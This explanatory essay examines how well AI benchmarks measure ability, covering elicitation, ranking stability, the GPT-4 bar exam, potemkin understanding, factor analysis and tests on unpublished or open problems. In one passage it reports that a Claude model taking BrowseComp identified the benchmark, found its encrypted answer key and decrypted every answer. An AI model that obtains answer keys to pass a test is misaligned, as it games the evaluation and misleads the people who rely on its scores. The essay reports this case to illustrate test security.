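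Most leading models can also work through a problem at length before answering, and testers decide how much of this to allow. On the leaderboard for professional tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Fable 5.1 scores 68.6 percent at a setting called "Max" and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 67.8 percent at "High". The margins of error are about 5 points, so the two are practically tied. The labels don't show whether the models used similar amounts of computation, and a buyer with a fixed budget might find one clearly better.

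### Why a low score is weak evidence

Wang and Heckel found that some models with very low scores could do much better after training that taught them hardly any answers. They trained each model on a single question with its answer. Then they had it answer each of the benchmark's questions many times and trained it towards the answer it gave most often, without telling it which answers were correct.

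After training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6 to 40.5 percent on MATH500. A version that other researchers had already trained for reasoning fell from 50.0 to 46.3 percent after the same procedure. The gap between the two models shrank from 49 points to less than 6. The scores before training come from earlier papers, so a change of prompt may account for part of the rise, but that would also be an effect of elicitation.

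The results were similar for a family of mathematics models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where an average gap of 27 points almost disappeared. One model, trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training improves reasoning itself. They limited every answer to 3,072 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length and so made the gaps look smaller than they are.

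A small Gemma model correctly diagnosed 21.9 percent of a set of clinical cases before the training, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3 percent afterward. After the training, two Qwen models scored about as well as doctors who had taken the same test. But the procedure can fail. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step with another model, that model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of its responses and scored 25 percent. A tester who saw only that result might have concluded that the model could diagnose only appendicitis.

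Unfamiliar formats can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Among the older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, MMLU scores stayed close to guessing until training compute reached about 10²² operations. Once the models had been given 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about a twentieth of that compute. Some smaller models evidently knew a little of what MMLU tests, even though they had at first scored close to guessing.

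Some simple arithmetic shows how much a failure should count. Suppose testers think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability. A model without it always fails their test, while a model with it passes 60 percent of the time, because the prompt and tools don't always bring it out. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is still 29 percent:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

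If the test brought out the ability 95 percent of the time, a failure would reduce the chance that the model has it to about 5 percent. Testers can therefore make a low score more informative by trying different prompts, better tools, a larger reasoning budget and some fine-tuning. But the attempts have to differ in ways that could affect the score, because ten prompts that all ask for the letter of an answer will all underrate a model that can't answer by letter.

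In the maze experiment, too, the rats' errors hid what they had learned until food gave them a reason to use it. But the rats needed only one meal, while fine-tuning changes the model and may teach it part of the ability the tester hopes to reveal. Unlike the rats' errors, a model's formatting errors don't come from a lack of motivation.

How much this matters depends on why the model is being tested. A shop choosing a chatbot for its customers can reject a model that fails with ordinary prompts, because those are the prompts its customers will use. A company checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know the most help a determined person could get from it, and a failure with one prompt is very weak evidence of that.

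### Hardt's defence of rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both studies of training on the test task, accepts the usual complaints that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt wants to explain why the field still made real progress when researchers competed on public test sets for decades, against the advice of statisticians.

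He answers that models keep the same order on other tests even when their scores change. Much of his evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally also did well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later used messy web data to build ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. But accuracy changed even between similar datasets.

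In library cataloguing, *SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meaning. The models ranked in much the same order on an artificial test set as on two collections of real material. The agreement met a standard the researchers had set in advance, though it was lower than the 0.958 correlation between the two real collections.

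Rankings can be correct even when the answer key is faulty. Suppose two models get 90 and 80 percent of some yes-or-no questions right, but the key is wrong for a random 10 percent of them. Their measured scores will be about 82 and 74 percent, which are too low but in the right order. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, when the people labelling the data are unreliable, it's best for benchmarking to collect just one label per item. But the ranking may be wrong if the errors favour one model. On SWE-bench Verified, the faulty tests favoured models that had memorised the original fix, so they could have changed the ranking as well as the scores.

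Hardt's defence depends on the models being equally prepared. The designs in the ImageNot comparison all had the same training data, but language models train on different and mostly secret collections of text, so a weaker model can rank first because it was better prepared. Train-before-test is meant to make preparation equal again, but it is expensive and researchers lack the necessary access to closed models, so most published rankings still compare models that were prepared differently.

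Hardt also warns against combining many different tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three and loses on the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, its average rank becomes 2, and B moves ahead, although neither A nor B has changed.

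A combined ranking can also hide differences that matter to users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that one model tends to beat another more consistently within a particular language and type of task than in random groups of comparisons. For someone who wants creative writing in Romanian, a ranking based on that language and task is therefore more useful. This is consistent with the finding that equally prepared models rank similarly across tasks, because people usually compare models as released, with whatever preparation each has had.

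Finally, a score depends on someone being able to tell which answers are right. As models overtake the people who judge them, developers increasingly use other models as judges, and Hardt notes that these favour their own output. Researchers can correct for this with a small number of reliable human labels. But he reports that when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would, so 500 expert judgements would give at most the precision of 1,000.

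## Does a score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

Even if the judges agree on every mark, and the model has neither seen the questions nor practised the format, people still have to decide what to conclude from its score. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10 percent of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates must pass before they can practise law. People began to speculate about what this meant for lawyers.

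GPT-4's ranking on the bar exam was doubtful. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reports that, according to an MIT researcher, OpenAI may have compared GPT-4 with people who had already failed the exam at least once. If first-time candidates score one standard deviation higher than repeat candidates, with the same spread, a score that beats 90 percent of repeat candidates beats only about 61 percent of first-timers.

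GPT-4's performance on the bar exam was also uneven. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, the researcher Eric Martínez notes that it did particularly badly compared with practising lawyers on the essays, which he considers closer to lawyers' everyday work. His paper, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, also found that GPT-4's multiple-choice score depended on whether the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

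### What a pass assumes about a person

States let people who pass the bar exam practise law, even though the exam involves no clients, negotiations or boxes of documents. They do so because they assume several things about people.

People have limited memories, so a candidate can memorise many rules and some past questions, but not the answers to everything an examiner might ask. Someone who answers most of a long exam correctly has probably had to apply the rules to unfamiliar cases.

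Examiners also leave out many abilities because nearly every adult has them. A candidate who can write a good essay on contract law can almost certainly remember what a client said that morning, notice that a page is missing, and ask for help when confused.

Finally, people who do well in the exam are supposed to do better in the job, on average. Some of that correlation may be indirect. For instance, graduates who study hard for the exam probably also prepare hard for trials.

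An exam score doesn't automatically mean the same thing for a model as for a person. A model has read far more legal text than any person could, so its correct answers are weaker evidence that it can apply a rule to a new case. It might also write an excellent essay and then lose track of which party it represents. The correlation between exam scores and job performance comes from people, whose scores partly reflect their work habits, and a model's score does not.

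In Kane's scheme, the step from the exam to other questions of the same kind is as sound for a model as for a person, provided that the questions are a fair sample and the answers haven't leaked. But the step from the exam to legal practice needs new evidence. A law firm could collect some by testing the model on a sample of the firm's past cases.

Exam rules also help keep a person's score meaningful. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners disqualify a candidate who brings in the answers, however high the mark. A model's training data can also make a high mark hard to interpret, though training on it isn't cheating in this sense.

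### "Meaningless for bots"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an early version of this argument in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023). They suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on questions from its training data. But they thought the bigger problem was that language models solve problems differently from people, and in the subtitle they called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots".

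A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor compared GPT-4 to someone hearing a riddle. Nobody trains to answer riddles, but people who grew up with the same books and films have often heard a given riddle before. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could truthfully say that it hadn't trained GPT-4 for a particular exam, even if the training data included many similar questions.

Defenders of the exam results can reply that human exams have the same faults. Law graduates take cramming courses too. According to the NYSBA article, the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, isn't based on any particular state's law. And many physics students pass their courses without understanding force.

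This reply is a good reason to trust human exam results less, but not to trust a model's results more. A state that licenses a lawyer also has other evidence, usually including three years of law school. Narayanan and Kapoor's subtitle is still too strong, because a model that fails questions on contract law is unlikely to give good advice on contracts if testers have ruled out trouble with the format.

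### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state the assumption about shared human abilities as a formal condition. They argue that a few questions can show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku.

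They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. If H is the set of interpretations that people might have, a keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that

if f is in H and f matches f* on every question in the set, then f = f*

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others accept any poem with three lines. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would then be enough to test whether someone understands haiku, because both groups would wrongly say yes.

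But a machine might follow a rule no person would, such as accepting both 5-7-5 and 4-7-5 poems. It would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem and still be wrong about haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only facades.

They conclude that an exam made for people is valid for models if models can interpret concepts in the same ways as people. A slightly weaker condition is enough, since the exam still works if models make only some of the mistakes that people make and no others.

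### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

In one task, the models judged whether something was an example of the concept. The items included poems from competitions held after the models' training, games written by economics PhD students, and 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In another task, the models produced their own examples under constraints, such as a given number of players in a game. In a third, they edited an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing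 section of a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For the judging task, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Average potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
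| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models judged about 72 percent of the examples correctly, not that they misjudged more than half. An accuracy of 72 percent is still poor for models that had just defined the concepts.

GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When the researchers asked it to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it gave one that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no. A person who misunderstood the rhyme scheme would be unlikely to give that combination of answers.

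The researchers also tested whether models gave consistent answers. They asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

A more general test used questions from MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote and answered five related questions and then marked its own answers. It also wrote and marked slightly wrong answers, to check whether it approved everything. The marks differed from the expected ones about 31 percent of the time, a potemkin rate of 0.62.

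One MMLU question, for example, asked how two people are related if they share great-grandparents but not grandparents. Claude correctly chose second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and answered that they were third cousins. This answer was also correct, but Claude marked it wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers without anyone noticing. That is reasonable if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, but the rate may also include disagreements caused by a badly worded question or a slip in arithmetic.

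### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can clearly define a concept understands it, which is a weakness in their study. That may be true of haiku, but Mazur's students could recite Newton's third law without believing it applied to trucks and cars. If those students took similar tests on physics, they might also have high potemkin rates, although by definition only a machine can have potemkin understanding.

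The researchers considered that people might find their tasks hard too, and responded with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would provide much stronger evidence. This is especially true for the posts from Reddit, because two people who can both define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a stranger is committing it.

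They also considered the objection that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding, even in a person. They simulated a stricter test that required a correct definition and several correct judgements. They then counted a model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. The stricter test was only modestly better than a definition alone. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since even a model that is right 95 percent of the time meets it only about 60 percent of the time.

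The newest models in the study were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from January 2025, so its rates aren't reliable estimates for the models of late 2026. Training models to reason seems to have helped with some failures but not others. These two models very rarely contradicted themselves about their own examples, yet on the MMLU test o3-mini had a potemkin rate of 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.50.

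Whatever the rates are for newer models, anyone who uses a human exam to judge a model's understanding still needs evidence that the model makes only the kinds of mistakes the exam was designed to catch.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

That evidence has to come from outside the exam, and the three accounts of validity differ on where to look for it. Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations suits language models best.

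Borsboom's account requires a real attribute that causes the scores. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave as if it were reasoning. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not convincingly for anything as broad as reasoning. Defining reasoning as a pattern of behaviour would avoid the problem but would largely abandon the causal account, because one behaviour doesn't usually cause another.

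Freiesleben objects that Kane's account helps people justify a conclusion from a score but tells them little about what "reasoning" is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Networks are also more practical with models than with people, because researchers can easily run a model on another benchmark, but psychologists can rarely get the same people to take dozens of tests.

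Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write any questions. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, broad abilities above them, including reasoning and working memory, and a general ability at the top that would explain why the broad ones correlate.

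Researchers would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. A reasoning score would be a weighted average of these results. The theory predicts that this score will correlate with working memory and hardly at all with emotional intelligence. If it doesn't, researchers must revise either the benchmarks or the network.

The strongest objection is that this theory describes people. Human abilities may correlate because of how brains develop and what schools teach, and a model has no brain or schooling. Sühr and colleagues say in the title of a 2025 paper, which Freiesleben cites, that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific ones.

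Freiesleben accepts that the human network may not fit machines. He still prefers to start with it, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will assume the word means what it means for a person. If researchers define the word differently, their claims may mislead these people even when they are accurate about the model.

That is a good reason to start with human abilities, but Freiesleben's advice on what to do next is riskier. Some studies suggest that models are very good at reasoning and bad at working memory, which the human theory wouldn't predict. In such cases he would usually doubt the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. But if machines really have a different pattern of abilities, researchers will miss it if they keep adjusting the benchmarks until the results match the human pattern.

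### Factor analysis and item response theory

Researchers can test whether models have the human pattern of abilities by examining how their scores vary together. They mostly use two methods from psychology.

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests. Suppose many people take tests of algebra, geometry, vocabulary and spelling. The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.64, as do the two language tests, but each mathematics test correlates with each language test at only 0.20. A researcher could explain these correlations with two hidden variables, called factors, one for mathematics and one for language.

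If each mathematics test correlates at 0.8 with the mathematics factor, any two of them should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The factor accounts for 64 percent of the variation in each test. The other 36 percent is particular to that test and includes random error. If the two factors correlate at about 0.31, that also explains the 0.20 (0.8 × 0.31 × 0.8).

The calculation doesn't reveal what the factors are, so the researcher has to name them. Anything that raises several scores together can appear as a factor. In the hypothetical school where reading improved both recall and understanding, reading could have appeared as a factor in an analysis with enough tests, even though nobody had measured it.

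Item response theory works with individual questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The chance of a correct answer is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and about 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. A fuller version adds the chance of guessing correctly and a measure of how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With four options, the chance when ability equals difficulty rises to 62.5 percent (25 percent plus half of the remaining 75).

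The simple version, which gives each model a single ability score, shows little about what a test measures. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* that it ranks models in the same order as their average scores on the same questions. They use it to save money by giving each model only the questions whose difficulty suits its ability. To find out whether a benchmark mixes several abilities, researchers need a version that gives each model more than one ability score.

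### Do models have human abilities?

Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit the theory of human abilities to AI models. According to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), they used 591 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. They grouped the leaderboard's tests under human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit.

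A model with two factors did fit. One factor affected every test and explained 65.6 percent of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac called this factor "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence tests.

Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so size can make scores on unrelated tests correlate. People have no single design parameter with this effect. He therefore proposed a statistical model in which size influences a set of abilities, and each test score depends on those abilities plus some error. He also replaced the usual straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores can't fall far below the level of guessing or rise above 100 percent.

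He tested this on 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and working out who has which object after a series of swaps. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

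Kearns concludes that including size revealed the general factor to be an illusion, but his own results don't support this well. When he used the S-shaped curve without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as before. The dominant factor therefore broke up because of the curve, and adding size made little difference.

Model size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for size. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained 25 percent of the variation in the general factor. Some of the rest may come from better training data or methods, which can also improve many abilities at once.

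Kearns then left out each task in turn and predicted how the best-performing models would do on it. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that treats all variation as ability and none as error, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the rival method wasn't statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single task. Both methods clearly did better than size alone in this test, so a model's scores on other tasks contain useful information that its size doesn't.

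The three factors don't closely match familiar human abilities. The first is strongest in counting and simple parsing. The second combines logical deduction with sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes. The third involves keeping track of several steps and appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns argues that researchers should infer models' abilities from data like these instead of adopting a whole theory from cognitive science.

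There is some evidence for the objection to Freiesleben's starting point, but it isn't conclusive. The leaderboard's tests weren't designed to separate the abilities in the human theory, so the tests themselves might explain a poor fit. Many downloadable models are also slightly altered copies of one another, so 4,395 models provide less independent evidence than 4,395 people would. All of Kearns's tasks come from one multiple-choice benchmark.

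### BenchMIRT

Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models, released *BenchMIRT* in September 2026. *BenchMIRT* applies a version of item response theory that estimates several abilities to a wider range of material, using the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

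The researchers didn't give the program any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared when they repeated the analysis from scratch. Most but not all benchmarks fell where their designers had intended.

BBQ is meant to test whether models rely on social stereotypes. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model that assumes old people can't use apps will get it wrong, but so may a model that loses track of who did what. BBQ scores depend much more on general reasoning than on safety, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

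WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computers. A model gets a better safety score if it doesn't provide this knowledge, whether it refuses to or lacks the knowledge. Models that were better at reasoning tended to get worse safety scores. A weak model can therefore look safe on WMDP just because it lacks the knowledge, even if it wouldn't refuse to help.

Parts of the same benchmark can also measure different things. HarmBench includes requests for phishing emails, which were closely related to the safety dimension, and requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which were much less closely related to it. Ai2 notes that such findings don't necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed. But a company that wants to know whether its model would help a scammer should look at the phishing questions separately.

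Ai2 found two dimensions, reasoning and safety, partly because it chose benchmarks for reasoning and safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three main factors within safety alone: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The number of abilities researchers find therefore depends on which tests and models they include, as well as on how models work.

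Psychologists usually have far more test-takers than questions, but Ai2 had 340 times as many questions as models. It had to estimate each question's difficulty and its relation to two dimensions from at most 100 answers. This makes the estimate for any single question much less certain, though patterns across hundreds of questions may still be quite reliable.

### What benchmark designers report

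BenchMIRT examines benchmarks after people have run many models on them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how carefully designers had considered validity when building them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered questions about each.

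Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8 percent of those definitions contested, often because they concerned something people disagree about, such as "harmlessness". About 41 percent of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) therefore gave a definition that most researchers would accept.

| What the paper included | Share of papers |
|---|---|
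| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human scores | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many relied on material from human exams or older benchmarks. Bean and colleagues use the AIME to show how reusing such material can go wrong. This US mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which models have often struggled with.

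These percentages describe what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued for it. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences. Still, the figure for statistical tests is low enough that many reported differences between models may well be due to chance.

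Psychologists aren't necessarily much better at this, since Schimmack makes a similar complaint about their own popular measures. But they have had standards for validating tests since the 1950s, and Bean and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt similar ones. They recommend that designers:

- define what they want to measure, including what they leave out
- check that other skills, such as following a strict answer format, don't affect the score
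- choose questions that represent the whole range of relevant tasks
- explain the limitations of any material they reuse
- test for leaked questions and keep some questions private
- report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models
- study the mistakes models make
- explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of what they defined

Bean and colleagues try this out on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its designers said clearly what kind of problems it contained, wrote them from scratch and reported results over several runs. They also gave their model a calculator so that slips in arithmetic wouldn't hide good reasoning. Bean and colleagues would rather build this into the scoring, so that every model gets the same help. The designers didn't keep a private set of questions or analyse the models' mistakes. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics,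 but they want a clearer explanation from anyone who treats its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

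## What evidence shows that an AI system can do more than recall?

Even a well-designed benchmark such as GSM8K has answers that someone wrote before the test, so a high score could come partly from memory. A model can't have recalled an answer that didn't exist anywhere before the test.

To show that an AI system can do more than recall, a test must require new answers as well as new questions. "Where does Australia's parliament meet?" is a reworded version of "What is the capital of Australia?", but the answer to both is "Canberra". Rewording benchmark questions therefore only partly removes the effect of memory.

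Test questions whose answers don't exist yet are also more secure than those whose answers are hidden. Huxiu's Chinese essay on AI testing, *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a test of web research. After hundreds of searches failed to answer one question, the model identified the benchmark, found a copy of the encrypted answers and decrypted all 1,266 of them.

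A new answer rules out rote recall, but it doesn't establish understanding or broader ability. There are about 8 million billion ways to choose two eight-digit numbers, so hardly any of their products have ever appeared in print, yet a pocket calculator gets them all right. Nobody concludes from this that the calculator understands numbers or could do anything besides arithmetic. A model may also build a new answer largely from recalled facts and methods.

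### Invented languages

One way to test for more than recall is to invent the material. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of made-up languages to language models and asked them to write in those languages, without showing them any examples. People often use "stochastic parrot", a term Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, to mean that language models only reuse surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. The invented rules went against ordinary usage, so a model that wrote whatever looked most likely would break them.

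The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. In one group of tasks, they listed letter pairs that are rare in English and told the models to write either an ordinary English story or a story in a new language built from those pairs. In a third prompt, they asked for an English story and listed no pairs. The table shows the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the rare list.

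| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An English story, with no list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An English story, with the list | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| A story in the new language, with the list | 57% | 71% | 63% |

Seeing the list had only a small effect unless the prompt also included an instruction to use it. The models were therefore responding to the instruction's meaning, not just repeating unusual letters. The exception was Llama, which had no training in following instructions and didn't use the rare pairs reliably more often when instructed to.

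In another group of tasks, the models had to add a second, irrelevant verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". All of them produced such verbs, but only some did so consistently. The two verbs became less similar in meaning when the rule was worded to emphasize that they should be unrelated.

The hardest tasks were translations that combined new words, endings and word orders. In one of them, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying couldn't help. Some models still matched the answer key exactly. Those matches are much stronger evidence than the results of the researchers' other test, which measured only whether the outputs were closer to the key than random strings were.

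Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, and only in unrelated contexts. This makes it unlikely that the prompts and answers were in GPT-4o's training data, although nobody outside OpenAI can search all of that data.

The results are evidence against the claim that models can only reuse surface patterns, but models may still rely on such patterns heavily, since merely listing the rare letters had some effect on every model. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that models can form some abstractions, not that they understand language as people do. They also warn that plausible text doesn't reveal how a model produced it, so a model can do well on a benchmark that doesn't measure what its designers intended.

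### Unpublished problems

Invented languages are new to a model, but they are artificial. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less. Each problem came with specific values to substitute, so most answers were numbers that were hard to guess.

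One problem concerns the Page time, a quantity from research on how information escapes from black holes. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, and this problem is the four-dimensional case. A solver has to adapt the published equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at points where the equations break down. The work took one of the paper's authors about a day.

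| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The weaker models' mistakes on the Page time problem show how memory alone can fail. When Gemini and GLM had web access, they used the published five-dimensional formulas without making the changes that four dimensions require.

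But memory also helped the strong models. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature that the prompts didn't include, yet taking away web search made little difference. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, and so already knew much of what they needed to work out the new answers.

Some of the best evidence against rote recall comes from answers that the researchers first marked wrong. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the experts on several problems. When they rechecked their work, the experts found subtle errors, and their corrected answers matched the model's. If Astra had memorised the experts' original solutions, it would have repeated those errors.

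Other problems may still have leaked, because some of the experts had used AI tools while solving them. The researchers also ran each model only once, so a difference of three problems could be due to chance.

The problems are also narrow. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend an existing result. Someone else has already chosen a question that has a definite answer. In the researchers' experience, models are poor at judging which problems are interesting, or at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one still worth solving. They had no measurements of this, but it may help explain why no AI agent working alone had yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

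Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI, is a similar test. The best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

If the models hadn't improved at mathematics, Astra would have had to recall the answers to about 97 percent of the problems that the best model of July 2025 couldn't solve (0.926 / 0.95). The revision may have changed some of the questions, but it can't plausibly explain a rise that large. As with TheoPhysEval, the score covers only problems whose answers somebody already knew.

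### Open problems

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so the person who sets it can't leak the answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI solutions to such problems an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

One example concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, though possibly more slowly than 2ⁿ.

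OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, according to The New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, ten days before OpenAI's release. The algorithm needs 2^o(n) steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

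Researchers had assumed the hypothesis was true in many published results about which problems are hard, so a model that only repeated what it had read would have been more likely to defend the hypothesis than refute it.

An internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The conjecture was that there are no "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers construct such spheres.

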